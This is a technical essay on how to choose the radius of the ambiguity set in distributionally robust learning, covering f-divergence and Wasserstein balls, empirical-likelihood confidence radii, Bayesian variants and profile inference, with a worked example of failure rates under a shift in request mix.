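# Choosing the radius of the ambiguity set in distributionally robust learning

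## What the radius is and the two jobs it is given

Distributionally robust learning builds and checks models that aim to work on data unlike the data used to build and check them. Ordinary methods score a model by its average loss on one dataset, while distributionally robust methods use the highest average loss over all probability distributions within a fixed distance of that dataset. This distance, called the radius, sets how much change the model has to withstand. The mathematics works for any radius, so its value has to be chosen on other grounds.

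### From average loss to worst-case loss

Take a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ and a loss $\ell(\theta, z)$, which measures how badly the model does on an example $z$. If all that matters is whether the model fails, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the average loss is the failure rate. Ordinary training picks the parameters with the lowest average over the $n$ examples in the sample:

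$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta, z_i) \;=\; \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_P\,\ell(\theta, Z),$$

where $P$ gives each example in the sample the weight $1/n$. In their survey of the field, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the weakness of this approach to the assumption that someone knows the right distribution. A sample is never quite right, and some parameters score well on it by luck. Minimisation tends to pick those. Several fields have their own name for the effect; in machine learning it is overfitting.

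The robust version puts a maximum inside the minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\, D(Q,P)\le r} \; \mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell(\theta, Z).$$

Here $P$ is the base distribution, usually the training sample, and $D$ is a measure of distance between distributions. The ambiguity set contains every distribution $Q$ within distance $r$ of the base, and $r$ is its radius. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss over this set. When $\theta$ is fixed, computing the inner maximum is a stress test of a finished model. The formula does not include the target distribution, on which the model will be deployed. The user hopes that the target lies inside the set, or at least near it.

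The radii of interest lie between two extremes. At radius zero, the set contains only the base, and the problem is ordinary training. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022) point out in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that if the set contains all possible distributions, the problem becomes classical robust optimisation, which discards probabilities and guards against the single worst outcome.

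The min-max idea is older than the radius. Both surveys credit it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 worked out how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye gave the field its present name in 2010. Much of the early work followed Scarf and described the ambiguity set by moments such as the mean and variance. But very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets include implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. According to Kuhn and colleagues, that defect led Ben-Tal and co-authors in 2013, and Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016, to build the set as a neighbourhood of a reference distribution instead. The radius is the size of that neighbourhood. This construction is still standard, and *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats the two main kinds, f-divergence balls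 and Wasserstein balls, as the canonical examples.

### The distances

An f-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. If an outcome has probability $p$ under the base and $q$ under the shifted distribution, the divergence is the sum of $p\,f(q/p)$ over all outcomes, for some convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. Two choices of $f$ matter most here. The chi-square divergence is

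$$\chi^2(Q,P)=\sum \frac{(q-p)^2}{p},$$

the squared proportional change in each probability, averaged over the base. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\sum q \,\ln\frac{q}{p},$$

the average, over outcomes from the shifted distribution, of the log of how much likelier the shift has made them. Conventions differ between papers. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, work with half the chi-square divergence above, so their radius for the same set is half as large.

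Total variation, $\tfrac12\sum|q-p|$, is also an f-divergence. It is the fraction of probability that must be moved to turn $p$ into $q$, and also the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ assign to any one event.

The Wasserstein distance works differently. It requires a prior choice of distance $d(z,z')$ between individual outcomes, and then measures the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other:

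$$W(Q,P)=\min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_\gamma\, d(Z,Z'),$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all plans for moving the probability of $P$ into the shape of $Q$. If every pair of different outcomes lies at distance one, this is total variation again.

The distances differ in how they treat support, the set of outcomes to which a distribution gives positive probability. The chi-square and KL formulas give an infinite result when $p=0$ and $q>0$, so no finite radius includes a distribution with an outcome that the base lacks. When the base is the training sample, the ambiguity set therefore contains only reweighted versions of the training examples, and a new kind of request is infinitely far away. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticizes these divergences for this reason, arguing that the resulting sets leave out too many relevant distributions. A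 Wasserstein ball does include new outcomes, provided that they are close enough to old ones or carry little enough probability. A total variation ball of radius $r$ includes distributions that place up to a share $r$ of their probability on new outcomes of any kind, though most of the literature, as Kuhn and colleagues note, adds a condition that excludes them. If the base and shifted distributions are swapped in KL, it stays finite when new outcomes appear but becomes infinite when old ones vanish.

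### A running example

Suppose a model answers two kinds of requests. Ordinary requests make up 90% of the base, and the model fails on 2% of them. Hard requests make up the other 10%, and it fails on 20% of those. Its overall failure rate is $0.9\times 0.02+0.1\times 0.20=3.8\%$. In deployment, the share of hard requests doubles to 20% while the failure rate on each kind stays the same, so the overall rate rises to $0.8\times 0.02+0.2\times 0.20=5.6\%$.

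The chi-square divergence for this shift is $0.1^2/0.9+0.1^2/0.1=0.111$. Hard requests contribute 90% of it, because a change of ten percentage points is proportionally larger for the rarer kind of request. The KL divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.9)+0.2\ln 2$, or about 0.044.

| Distance | Size of the shift from 90/10 to 80/20 | Outcomes absent from the base |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.111 | Excluded at every radius |
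| KL | 0.044 | Excluded at every radius |
| Total variation | 0.10 | Included, up to a share equal to the radius |
| Wasserstein | 0.10 times the distance between an ordinary and a hard request | Included, at a cost that grows with their distance |

A radius of 0.1 thus means little unless we know which distance it is measured in. For the Wasserstein distance, its meaning also depends on how far apart the user has placed the two kinds of request.

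It also depends on how finely one describes the requests. By the data-processing inequality, which holds for every f-divergence, applying a function to the outcomes, such as grouping them into categories, can lower but never raise the divergence between two distributions. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) write in *Fano's inequality for random variables* that transforming the data "can only reduce the ability to distinguish between two probability distributions". In the example, if an observer records only whether each answer failed, the two distributions have failure rates of 3.8% and 5.6%. Their chi-square divergence is 0.0089, about a twelfth of the divergence for the mix of requests.

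Dividing the requests into finer categories can raise the divergence. Suppose the hard requests are long documents and questions in rare languages, each 5% of all requests, and the model fails on 20% of both. If the whole increase falls on the long documents, which go from 5% to 15%, the divergence is 0.211, while the failure rate in deployment is still 5.6%. So 0.111 is a lower bound on the chi-square distance between the full distributions of requests, and the distance equals 0.111 only if the mix of requests within each of the two original categories stayed the same.

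### What a given radius does to the loss

For chi-square balls the worst-case loss has a simple form, and the derivation is short. Write each shifted probability as $q=p(1+u)$, so that $u$ is the proportional change in that outcome. Probabilities sum to one before and after, so $u$ averages to zero under the base, and the chi-square divergence is the average of $u^2$. The rise in expected loss is the average of $u$ times the amount by which the loss exceeds its mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average cannot exceed the root mean square of $u$, at most $\sqrt r$, times the standard deviation of the loss. Hence

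$$\max_{Q:\,\chi^2(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P\,\ell+\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

The two sides are equal when $u$ is proportional to the excess loss, so the worst distribution raises the probability of each outcome in proportion to how far its loss exceeds the average. As Duchi and Namkoong show, this choice is allowed as long as it makes no probability negative, which holds for small enough radii whenever the loss is bounded and not constant.

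In the example, the outcomes are the two kinds of request, with losses of 0.02 and 0.20. The mean is 0.038 and the standard deviation is 0.054. A radius of 0.111 has a square root of one third, so the worst case is the mean plus a third of the standard deviation, or $0.038+0.018=5.6\%$. The worst distribution in the ball is the one that doubles the share of hard requests. The formula stays exact up to a radius of 9, where every request is hard and the failure rate is 20%, and increasing the radius further does not change the worst case.

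The same radius gives a very different answer if the outcomes are individual successes and failures. The loss is then 0 or 1, its standard deviation is 0.191, and the worst case at radius 0.111 is 10.2%. In the distribution that attains this worst case, hard requests make up about 13% of the total, and the failure rates rise to about 5.5% on ordinary requests and 42% on hard ones. A covariate shift changes the mix of inputs but keeps the relation of outcomes to inputs, while a conditional shift changes that relation. A ball over the two kinds of request contains only covariate shifts, but a ball over individual results contains both kinds of shift.

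Kuhn and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to prove that a square-root formula also holds approximately for other smooth f-divergences at small radii, after adjusting for scale. KL is about half of chi-square for small shifts, so its formula has $2r$ in place of $r$. With the KL size from the example, the formula gives 5.4%, and the exact answer is 5.6%. For a Wasserstein ball, the bound is the mean loss plus the radius times the steepest rate at which the loss changes from one outcome to another. The increase over the mean loss is therefore proportional to the radius, whereas under chi-square a radius a hundred times smaller still produces a tenth of the increase.

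The radius also affects which model the min-max rule selects. A second model that fails on 4.5% of each kind of request has a worst case of 4.5% at every radius, because its loss does not vary between the two kinds. The first model's worst case is lower only while $0.038+0.054\sqrt r$ stays below 0.045, which holds for radii under about 0.017. Above that, the rule selects the second model. Its failure rate is 0.7 points higher than the first model's if deployment looks like the base, and 1.1 points lower if the hard share doubles. Duchi and Namkoong saw a similar trade-off in their classification experiments, where the robust method improved performance on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones.

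### Sampling error and distribution shift

People use the radius for two purposes. One is to cover sampling error, the gap between a finite sample and the population it came from. The other is to cover distribution shift, a difference between that population and the target distribution. Both appear in the formula as a distance from $P$, so they are easy to confuse, but only sampling error shrinks as data accumulate.

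With two kinds of request, the chi-square distance between a sample of $n$ requests and its population averages about $1/n$, which is 0.01 for a hundred requests and 0.0001 for ten thousand. A radius of 0.0001 around the example's base gives a worst-case failure rate of 3.85%. That radius is about the right order of magnitude to allow for sampling error, but it is too small to cover a deployment in which the failure rate is 5.6%. The shift in the example is 0.111 however many requests the developer collects, because more data from the base only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong population.

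Much of the theory concerns sampling error alone. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observe that most existing guarantees require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows, so the method addresses overfitting but not substantial distribution shifts. For Wasserstein balls, they bound the model's excess loss in deployment by a sum with two terms that depend on the radius. The first is proportional to the distance between the target distribution and the nearest member of the ambiguity set, and it falls to zero once the set is large enough to contain the target. The second is a penalty for caution that rises with the radius, so enlarging the set beyond that point only loosens the bound.

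Striking that balance requires some knowledge of the shift. Li and colleagues note that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible without information beyond the training sample, and they assume that the user knows either the size or the direction of the shift. The main difficulty in choosing a radius seems to be that information about a future shift has to come from outside the sample, whereas long-established statistical methods can estimate sampling error from the sample itself.

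The main proposals differ in what they base the radius on. One uses a confidence level, making the set just large enough to contain the population with, say, 95% probability. For f-divergences, the radius is then a quantile of the chi-square distribution divided by the sample size. For Wasserstein balls, *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) similarly interprets the radius as the threshold of a hypothesis test at a chosen significance level. Another proposal is to tune the radius like any other setting, by cross-validation or on held-out shifts, which are data from a different place, time or population kept out of training. A developer with records from several sites or years can instead base the radius on the measured distances between them. In the remaining proposals, the user judges something more familiar than a distance, either how easily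 a statistical test could tell the shifted distribution from the base or how much loss is tolerable.

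## Setting the radius as a confidence level with empirical likelihood

The argument for setting the radius statistically is that anyone who states a margin of error should also say how often it fails. A radius set at 95% confidence has a known failure rate, unlike one picked because it looks reasonable. A sceptic can check that rate by drawing many samples from a known distribution, building the ambiguity set around each, and counting how often the worst-case loss falls below the true loss. Two teams with the same data and confidence level will also get the same radius, so neither can choose one that favours its own model. The radius shrinks as data accumulate, so a developer with a large sample gives up almost nothing for the extra caution.

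The simplest rule, already mentioned, is to make the set large enough to contain the population with 95% probability. Whenever it does, the worst-case loss over the set is at least the true loss for every model at once. Ben-Tal and co-authors used this rule. Lam (2016) shows in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* that with $k$ outcomes, the chi-square quantile divided by the sample size $n$ to set the radius has $k-1$ degrees of freedom. (A chi-square variable with $m$ degrees of freedom is the sum of $m$ squared independent standard normal variables.) The guarantee is valid but usually far too cautious. A method Art Owen introduced in 1988 leads to a smaller set whose error rate is exact in large samples.

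### Empirical likelihood step by step

Suppose a finished model has losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ on a sample, with mean $\bar\ell$ and variance $s^2$, and we want a confidence interval for its expected loss in the population. We give each example a weight $w_i$, with the weights summing to one. If the weights were the true probabilities, the chance of drawing this sample would be proportional to the product of the $w_i$, which is largest when every weight is $1/n$. The ratio $\prod_i n w_i$ measures how much less likely the sample is under the weights $w_i$ than under equal weights.

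Next, take a candidate value $\mu$ for the expected loss and look for the weights that make the weighted mean equal to $\mu$ at the least cost in likelihood:

$$R(\mu)=\max_w\Big\{\prod_{i=1}^n n w_i \;:\; \sum_i w_i\ell_i=\mu,\ \sum_i w_i=1,\ w_i\ge 0\Big\}.$$

This is a search for the nearest distribution with mean $\mu$, because $-2\log R(\mu)$ is $2n$ times a KL divergence whose first argument is the equal weights rather than the shifted distribution. Owen proved that at the true mean $-2\log R$ tends to a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom if the losses are independent draws with finite, positive variance. The 95% quantile is 3.84, so the interval keeps every candidate $\mu$ for which $-2\log R(\mu)$ is at most 3.84.

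Suppose the model in the running example fails on 380 of 10,000 requests, or 3.8%. A candidate rate of 4.0% requires giving each failure about 5% more weight, and $-2\log R$ is 1.06, so we keep it. A candidate rate of 4.5% gives 12.0, so we reject it. The rates we keep range from 3.44% to 4.19%.

The reason for the chi-square limit is easiest to see if we replace Owen's divergence with the chi-square divergence. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that bounds the worst-case loss also works in reverse: the least chi-square divergence that moves the mean from $\bar\ell$ to $\mu$ is $(\mu-\bar\ell)^2/s^2$, as long as no weight has to be negative. Multiply by $n$ and the result is

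$$\frac{n(\bar\ell-\mu)^2}{s^2}=\left(\frac{\bar\ell-\mu}{s/\sqrt n}\right)^2.$$

At the true mean, the quantity in brackets is the sampling error divided by its standard error. By the central limit theorem, it approaches a standard normal variable, so its square approaches a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom. The difference between Owen's $-2\log R$ and this square vanishes as $n$ grows.

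The variance does not need to be estimated separately because the reweighting already accounts for it. When losses are widely spread, less reweighting is needed to move their mean by a given amount. Statisticians call the empirical likelihood ratio pivotal because its limiting distribution involves nothing unknown. In *Empirical Likelihood Ratio Confidence Regions*, Owen (1990) extended the result from a single mean to several quantities at once and described it as a nonparametric version of Wilks' theorem, the standard result on likelihood ratios in models with a fixed number of parameters.

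The link to the radius is now short. A candidate mean stays in the interval if some reweighting of the sample within a fixed divergence attains it. The interval is therefore the range of expected losses over an ambiguity set, and its upper end is the worst-case loss. With the chi-square divergence the radius of that set is $3.84/n$. For 10,000 requests this is 0.000384, the standard deviation of the individual results is 0.191, and the worst case is

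$$0.038+\sqrt{0.000384}\times 0.191=4.17\%.$$

For a single finished model, the robust calculation at this radius gives the ordinary upper confidence limit, the mean plus 1.96 standard errors.

### From a finished model to a trained one

Training is harder to handle, because the developer uses one sample both to choose the parameters and to judge them. The lowest average loss in a sample is, on average, below the lowest loss achievable in the population. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, construct an interval for that lowest achievable loss. Its upper end is the value of the robust training problem,

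$$u_n=\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,D_f(Q,\hat P_n)\le \rho/n}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell(\theta,Z),$$

where $\hat P_n$ is the sample and $D_f$ an f-divergence. For the lower end $l_n$, a minimum over $Q$ replaces the maximum. If $\rho$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the probability that $[l_n,u_n]$ contains the lowest achievable loss tends to exactly $1-\alpha$. At 95%, $\rho$ is again 3.84.

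One degree of freedom is enough even for a model with many parameters, because the lowest achievable loss is a single number and, near a unique optimum, small errors in the parameters barely change it. To first order, only the sampling error in the loss of the best model matters. An earlier method by Lam and Zhou, which Duchi and colleagues criticise as too conservative, used as many degrees of freedom as there are independent directions in the gradient of the loss, which could mean a thousand for a model with a thousand parameters.

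Someone who needs only an upper limit can use a smaller set. A two-sided 95% interval misses on each side 2.5% of the time, so an upper limit that may fail 5% of the time needs only the 90% quantile, 2.71. In the example, the upper limit falls from 4.17% to 4.11%.

The theorem holds for every f-divergence that is smooth near $q=p$, after scaling so that $f''(1)=2$. The chi-square divergence already has this scale, while for KL the radius is half as large, $3.84/(2n)$. The choice makes no difference to first order because the square-root formula for the worst-case loss holds for all of them, up to a remainder:

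$$\max_{Q:\,D_f(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho/n}\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell(\theta,Z)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}\ell(\theta,Z)+\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_n}\ell(\theta,Z)}+\varepsilon_n(\theta).$$

The remainder $\varepsilon_n$ vanishes faster than $1/\sqrt n$, uniformly over the candidate parameters. Without this uniformity, training might settle on parameters for which the approximation is bad. To first order, then, robust training with this radius ranks models by their upper confidence limits, so between two models with the same average loss it favours the one whose losses vary less. Minimising the mean plus the standard-deviation penalty directly is hard to do reliably, because that objective is generally not convex, even when the loss is. The robust problem is convex whenever the loss is convex in the parameters.

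The main theorem requires that the examples be independent draws from one population, that the best parameters be unique, and that the loss have finite variance and change at a limited rate as the parameters change. A loss that counts failures violates the last condition during training, because it jumps when a small change in the parameters flips an answer from right to wrong. This is not a problem when the model is already fixed.

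Duchi and colleagues also analyze cases where some of these conditions fail. If several models tie for best, the limit depends on how their losses vary together. If two tie and their losses are uncorrelated with equal variance, the upper limit has to hold for both, so its coverage drops from 95% to $0.95^2$, or about 90%. Correlated data reduce coverage more. If users send similar requests in long sessions and this doubles the variance of the average, an interval built for 95% covers only 83% of the time. The remedy for such data is to cut the sequence into blocks, compute an upper limit in each, and set the margin from the spread between blocks.

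### Why one number needs a smaller set than a whole distribution

Lam compared the two kinds of radius in a simulation of a newsvendor, a seller who must order stock before knowing the demand. He fixed the order and drew 1,000 samples of 30 demands each from a known distribution. When the radius was chosen so that the ambiguity set would contain the whole distribution, an interval designed for 95% coverage contained the true expected cost 99.6% of the time with five possible demand values, and practically always with ten or more. When the radius was based on one degree of freedom, coverage stayed between 94% and 96%.

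The smaller set often does not contain the population distribution. With four possible outcomes and a radius of $3.84/n$, it contains it only about 72% of the time in large samples. With a continuous outcome it never does, because a reweighted sample puts positive probability on only finitely many points. Lam stresses this disconnection between the coverage of the set and the coverage of the loss, which contradicts the usual account of an ambiguity set as a region that probably contains the true distribution.

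This happens because a sample can differ from its population in $k-1$ independent directions, each adding about $1/n$ to the chi-square distance, but only one of these directions changes the expected loss of a given model. If the sample contains too many questions about cooking and too few about gardening, and the model is equally good at both, the distance grows but the error in the estimated failure rate does not. A set that must contain the population has to be large enough for all the directions together, and the worst-case calculation then applies the entire radius to the one direction that increases the loss.

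The value 3.84 gives coverage for only one model. To cover every model the developer might choose, Lam replaces it with the 95% quantile of the largest of many chi-square variables, one for each candidate model, using correlations between the models' losses estimated from the sample. If the losses are highly correlated, this quantile is only slightly above 3.84. With 100 models whose losses are uncorrelated, it is about 12. The values for the example with 10,000 requests follow.

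| What the 95% refers to | Quantile | Chi-square radius | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of one model, upper limit only | 2.71 | 0.000271 | 4.11% |
| Failure rate of one model, both limits | 3.84 | 0.000384 | 4.17% |
| Whole distribution with 4 outcomes | 7.81 | 0.000781 | 4.33% |
| Failure rates of 100 models with uncorrelated losses | 12.1 | 0.00121 | 4.46% |
| Whole distribution with 1,001 outcomes | 1,075 | 0.107 | 10.1% |

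The four outcomes are success and failure on ordinary and on hard requests. The last row shows how arbitrary the whole-distribution rule can become. There, the developer sorts the same results from the same model into 1,001 finer categories, and the worst-case failure rate more than doubles.

A larger set can also lead to worse decisions. *Likelihood Robust Optimization for Data-driven Problems* (Wang, Glynn and Ye, 2014) tested a whole-distribution set on a newsvendor problem with 1,000 past demands. When the true demand was exponential, the robust order cost 3.5% more than the best possible order, while the order chosen by treating the sample as the true distribution cost only 0.2% more. The robust order did 3.8% better in the worst case within its set. Whether that is worth the extra cost depends on whether demand might really change, which a confidence level doesn't measure.

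### Where the stated coverage fails

These guarantees hold in the limit of large samples, and actual coverage can be well below the target even with thousands of observations. Duchi and colleagues ran 1,250 simulations for each of several problems, with intervals meant to cover the optimal value 95% of the time. At 100 observations, actual coverage was 91% for a portfolio of 20 assets and 78% for a newsvendor problem. At 1,000 it was 95% and 93%. In a problem about the average of the worst losses, with heavy-tailed data, coverage was 53% at 1,000 observations and 67% at 10,000, and came close to 95% only at 100,000. The ordinary normal interval had 98% coverage in that problem at 1,000 observations. Owen had found that for a single mean his intervals are less affected by skewness than those based on Student's $t$, but that advantage evidently does not extend to every problem with long tails.

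Reweighting cannot create an outcome that the sample lacks. For a given sample size, coverage therefore has a ceiling below 100%, whatever the radius, which Tsao (2004) studied in *Bounds on Coverage Probabilities of the Empirical Likelihood Ratio Confidence Regions*. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 requests, and a developer tests it on 10,000. There is a 37% chance that the test contains no such error. Every reweighting of the sample then gives an error rate of zero, so the worst case is zero at every radius, and coverage cannot exceed 63%. For rare and serious failures, this limitation seems more important than the choice between 3.84 and 2.71. Emerson and Owen add that the chi-square calibration can also fall well short of its stated coverage when it is applied to many quantities at once.

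### Bayesian versions

A Bayesian treats the data as fixed and the population as uncertain. When requests fall into $d$ categories, the Bayesian starts with a prior over the category probabilities, updates it with the observed counts, and calculates the probability that the true loss exceeds the stated limit. Wang and colleagues made their set large enough to hold 95% of the posterior probability, which again gives $d-1$ degrees of freedom and the same excess caution.

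Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, requires only that any decision that meets a limit throughout the set also meets it in the population with, say, 95% posterior probability, so the set need not contain the population. He illustrates the difference from the usual frequentist guarantee with a manager who stocks many products. The frequentist guarantee is that her stocking decisions break their limit for at most 5% of the products that share the same true demand, while the Bayesian guarantee applies that bound to products that share the same sales record, provided that her prior describes demand correctly.

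Gupta proved that in large samples the smallest convex set with this property has a chi-square radius of $2.71/n$, which matches the one-sided radius that Duchi and colleagues derived from different premises. For finite samples he proposed slightly larger sets that are easy to compute. One of them uses the KL divergence in Owen's direction, with a radius of about $\ln(1/\alpha)/n$, or $3.0/n$ at 95%, regardless of the number of categories. The whole-distribution rule gives $15.1/n$ for twenty categories. In every direction, the ratio of the whole-distribution set's width to that of the smallest possible set grows with the square root of $d$.

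The set can be smaller than the usual confidence region when the quantity being limited is concave in the category probabilities, as expected losses and averages over the worst cases are. Gupta showed that the set has to be about as large as that region if the guarantee must also hold for even one particular convex quadratic function.

Other Bayesian methods centre their ambiguity sets on a parametric model, such as a normal distribution. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) computes a worst case around each plausible parameter value and averages these over the posterior. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) builds one ambiguity set from the whole posterior. Both depend on the model being roughly right. If the distribution of demand has two peaks and the model allows only one, the posterior can concentrate on parameter values that place the peak between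 them, and the set must then be very large to contain the true distribution.

Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, address this with a posterior that is less sensitive to outliers. They measure distance by the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest gap between the averages that two distributions give to any function in a chosen smooth class. To contain the population with a stated probability, the radius has to be at least

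$$\min_\theta D(P_\theta,P^\star)+C_n,$$

where $P^\star$ is the population and $P_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. The term $C_n$ is a known allowance for sampling error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The distance from the population to the closest member of the model family does not shrink, however much data arrive, and the user has to approximate it.

In their newsvendor experiments with 20 observations, the standard Bayesian sets gave a better balance of average cost and variability when the model was right, and the robust sets did better when 10% or 20% of the training data came from a contaminating source. But with two-peaked demand for five products, a plain ball around the sample beat the robust Bayesian set on both average cost and variability, so a developer with no reason to use a parametric model may not need one. The contamination tests are the closest this line of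 work comes to distribution shift, since the training and test data differ. The theory for that case accounts for the contaminated share explicitly, but the user again has to know that share.

### The same radius and a doubled hard share

Doubling the share of hard requests produces a chi-square divergence of 0.111, about 289 times the radius of 0.000384. The worst-case failure rate at that radius is 4.17%, but the rate in deployment is 5.6%, so the developer's upper limit is too low by 1.4 percentage points. If the developer records only whether each answer failed, the measured divergence falls to 0.0089, still 23 times the radius.

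At about 35 requests, $3.84/n$ equals 0.111, so a developer who had tested so few would have a radius large enough for the shift. This would be luck, since the radius is that large only because the sample is small.

The confidence radius also rarely changes which model is chosen. The steadier model from the earlier comparison, which fails on 4.5% of both kinds of request, is the better choice only at radii above 0.017, and the confidence radius, $3.84/n$, falls below 0.017 after about 230 requests. A developer with 10,000 requests would therefore choose the first model, just as they would with ordinary training.

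Defenders of the method can accept all of this. Duchi and colleagues and Lam define the true loss as the loss in the population that produced the sample, and the 95% refers to repeated samples from that population, so the guarantee doesn't cover a different one. A radius of order $1/n$ allows for differences that a statistical test on $n$ requests could barely detect, which is also the idea behind detection error probabilities. Such a test would easily detect a doubling of hard requests. The objection that a fixed 95% ignores how serious an error would be is separate.

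I find this reply convincing as a defence of the theorems, and it gives the confidence radius a modest use as a minimum. A radius chosen on other grounds that falls below $2.71/n$ does not allow for even the noise in one model's test results. But the reply does not justify calling a model robust because it was trained at this radius. In the example, the developer has prepared for a failure rate of 4.17% and will face one of 5.6%.

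## Setting the radius of a Wasserstein ball as a confidence level

Unlike an f-divergence ball around a sample, a Wasserstein ball can contain a continuous population distribution. We can therefore return to the simplest requirement, that the ball contain the population distribution with a stated probability, and choose the radius to meet it. The resulting radius is usable in a few dimensions, but it becomes so large in many dimensions that researchers weakened the requirement, much as they had done for f-divergences.

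### A ball that contains the population

Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn gave the first recipe in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*. They treat each example as a point in $d$-dimensional space and assume that the population has light tails, meaning that the average of $\exp(\|Z\|^a)$ is finite for some $a>1$. Any population confined to a bounded region meets this condition. A theorem by Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin then limits how far a sample $\hat P_n$ of $n$ independent points is likely to lie from its population $P^\star$. For distances $r$ up to 1, and any $d$ other than 2,

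$$\Pr\{W(\hat P_n,P^\star)\ge r\}\;\le\; c_1\exp\!\left(-c_2\,n\,r^{\max(d,2)}\right),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the tails and the dimension. Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability $\alpha$ and solving for $r$ gives the radius:

$$r_n(\alpha)=\left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\alpha)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)}.$$

The formula holds once $n$ is large enough to make this at most 1. The ball then contains the population distribution with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Unlike the empirical-likelihood guarantees, this guarantee does not rely on a large-sample limit.

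The trouble is the exponent. Apart from constants, the radius shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ when $d$ is above 2.

| Dimensions | Factor $n^{-1/\max(d,2)}$ for a million examples | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 4 times as much |
| 3 | 0.01 | 8 times as much |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1,024 times as much |
| 100 | 0.87 | $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as much |

In 100 dimensions, a million examples reduce the factor $n^{-1/d}$ to only 13% below its value for a single example. A sharper inequality would not help, because the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population is at least of order $n^{-1/d}$, as Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) point out in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference And Applications to Machine Learning*. A continuous population has probability in the gaps between the sample points, and any transport plan has to move that probability at least as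 far as the nearest point. In a $d$-dimensional unit cube, $n$ points leave gaps of roughly $n^{-1/d}$.

For example, suppose that requests are points in 100 dimensions, that an ordinary request lies one unit from a hard one, and that the radius is exactly $n^{-1/d}$. With 10,000 requests, the radius is 0.91. Turning every ordinary request in the running example into a hard one moves the distribution a Wasserstein distance of only 0.9, so the ball includes this case and the worst-case failure rate is at least 20%, the rate on hard requests. With a million requests, the same calculation still gives 19.5%, so the guarantee, though valid, is nearly useless.

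Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn warn against using their formula in practice. The constants from the proof make the ball larger than necessary, and the formula uses nothing from the training data except the sample size. They also note that a ball that does not contain the population distribution can still give a valid upper bound on the loss. They recommend calibrating the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation instead.

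### Profile inference

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy developed robust Wasserstein profile inference, which relaxes the requirement that the ball contain the population distribution. Let $\theta^\star$ be the parameters with the lowest expected loss in the population. If the loss is convex, $\theta$ is the best choice under a distribution $Q$ when the average gradient of the loss is zero, written $\mathbb{E}_Q\,h(Z,\theta)=0$. The method requires only that the ball contain at least one distribution that satisfies this equation at $\theta^\star$, and the population is one of many that do.

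The profile function measures how far away the nearest such distribution is:

$$R_n(\theta)=\min_Q\left\{D_s(Q,\hat P_n)\;:\;\mathbb{E}_Q\,h(Z,\theta)=0\right\}.$$

Here $D_s$ is the least average of (distance moved)$^s$ over all transport plans, and $s$ is the order of the transport cost. Order 1 gives the Wasserstein distance used so far, and order 2 averages squared distances. $R_n(\theta)$ is the smallest transport cost of altering the sample so that $\theta$ becomes optimal. The ball of distributions within transport cost $\delta$ of the sample contains one that makes $\theta^\star$ optimal exactly when $R_n(\theta^\star)\le\delta$. The smallest $\delta$ that achieves this with 95% probability is therefore the 95% quantile of $R_n(\theta^\star)$. This is Owen's construction with transport cost in place of likelihood.

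The simplest case is estimating the mean of a single number with standard deviation $\sigma$. Shifting every point by the same amount moves the sample mean $\bar z$ to a candidate value $\theta$ with the least transport, so $R_n(\theta)=|\bar z-\theta|^s$. At the true mean, $|\bar z-\theta|$ exceeds $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ about 5% of the time, so a budget of $(1.96\,\sigma)^s\,n^{-s/2}$ gives about 95% confidence.

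Blanchet and colleagues prove that the same scaling holds much more generally. If $\eta$ is the 95% quantile of the limiting distribution of $n^{s/2}R_n(\theta^\star)$, then

$$\delta=\eta\,n^{-s/2},\qquad r=\delta^{1/s}=\eta^{1/s}\,n^{-1/2}.$$

The budget shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for order 1 and like $1/n$ for order 2, but the radius, measured as a distance, shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in both cases. Papers that quote different rates are often describing the same radius in different units. In squared units, the concentration rate becomes $n^{-2/d}$.

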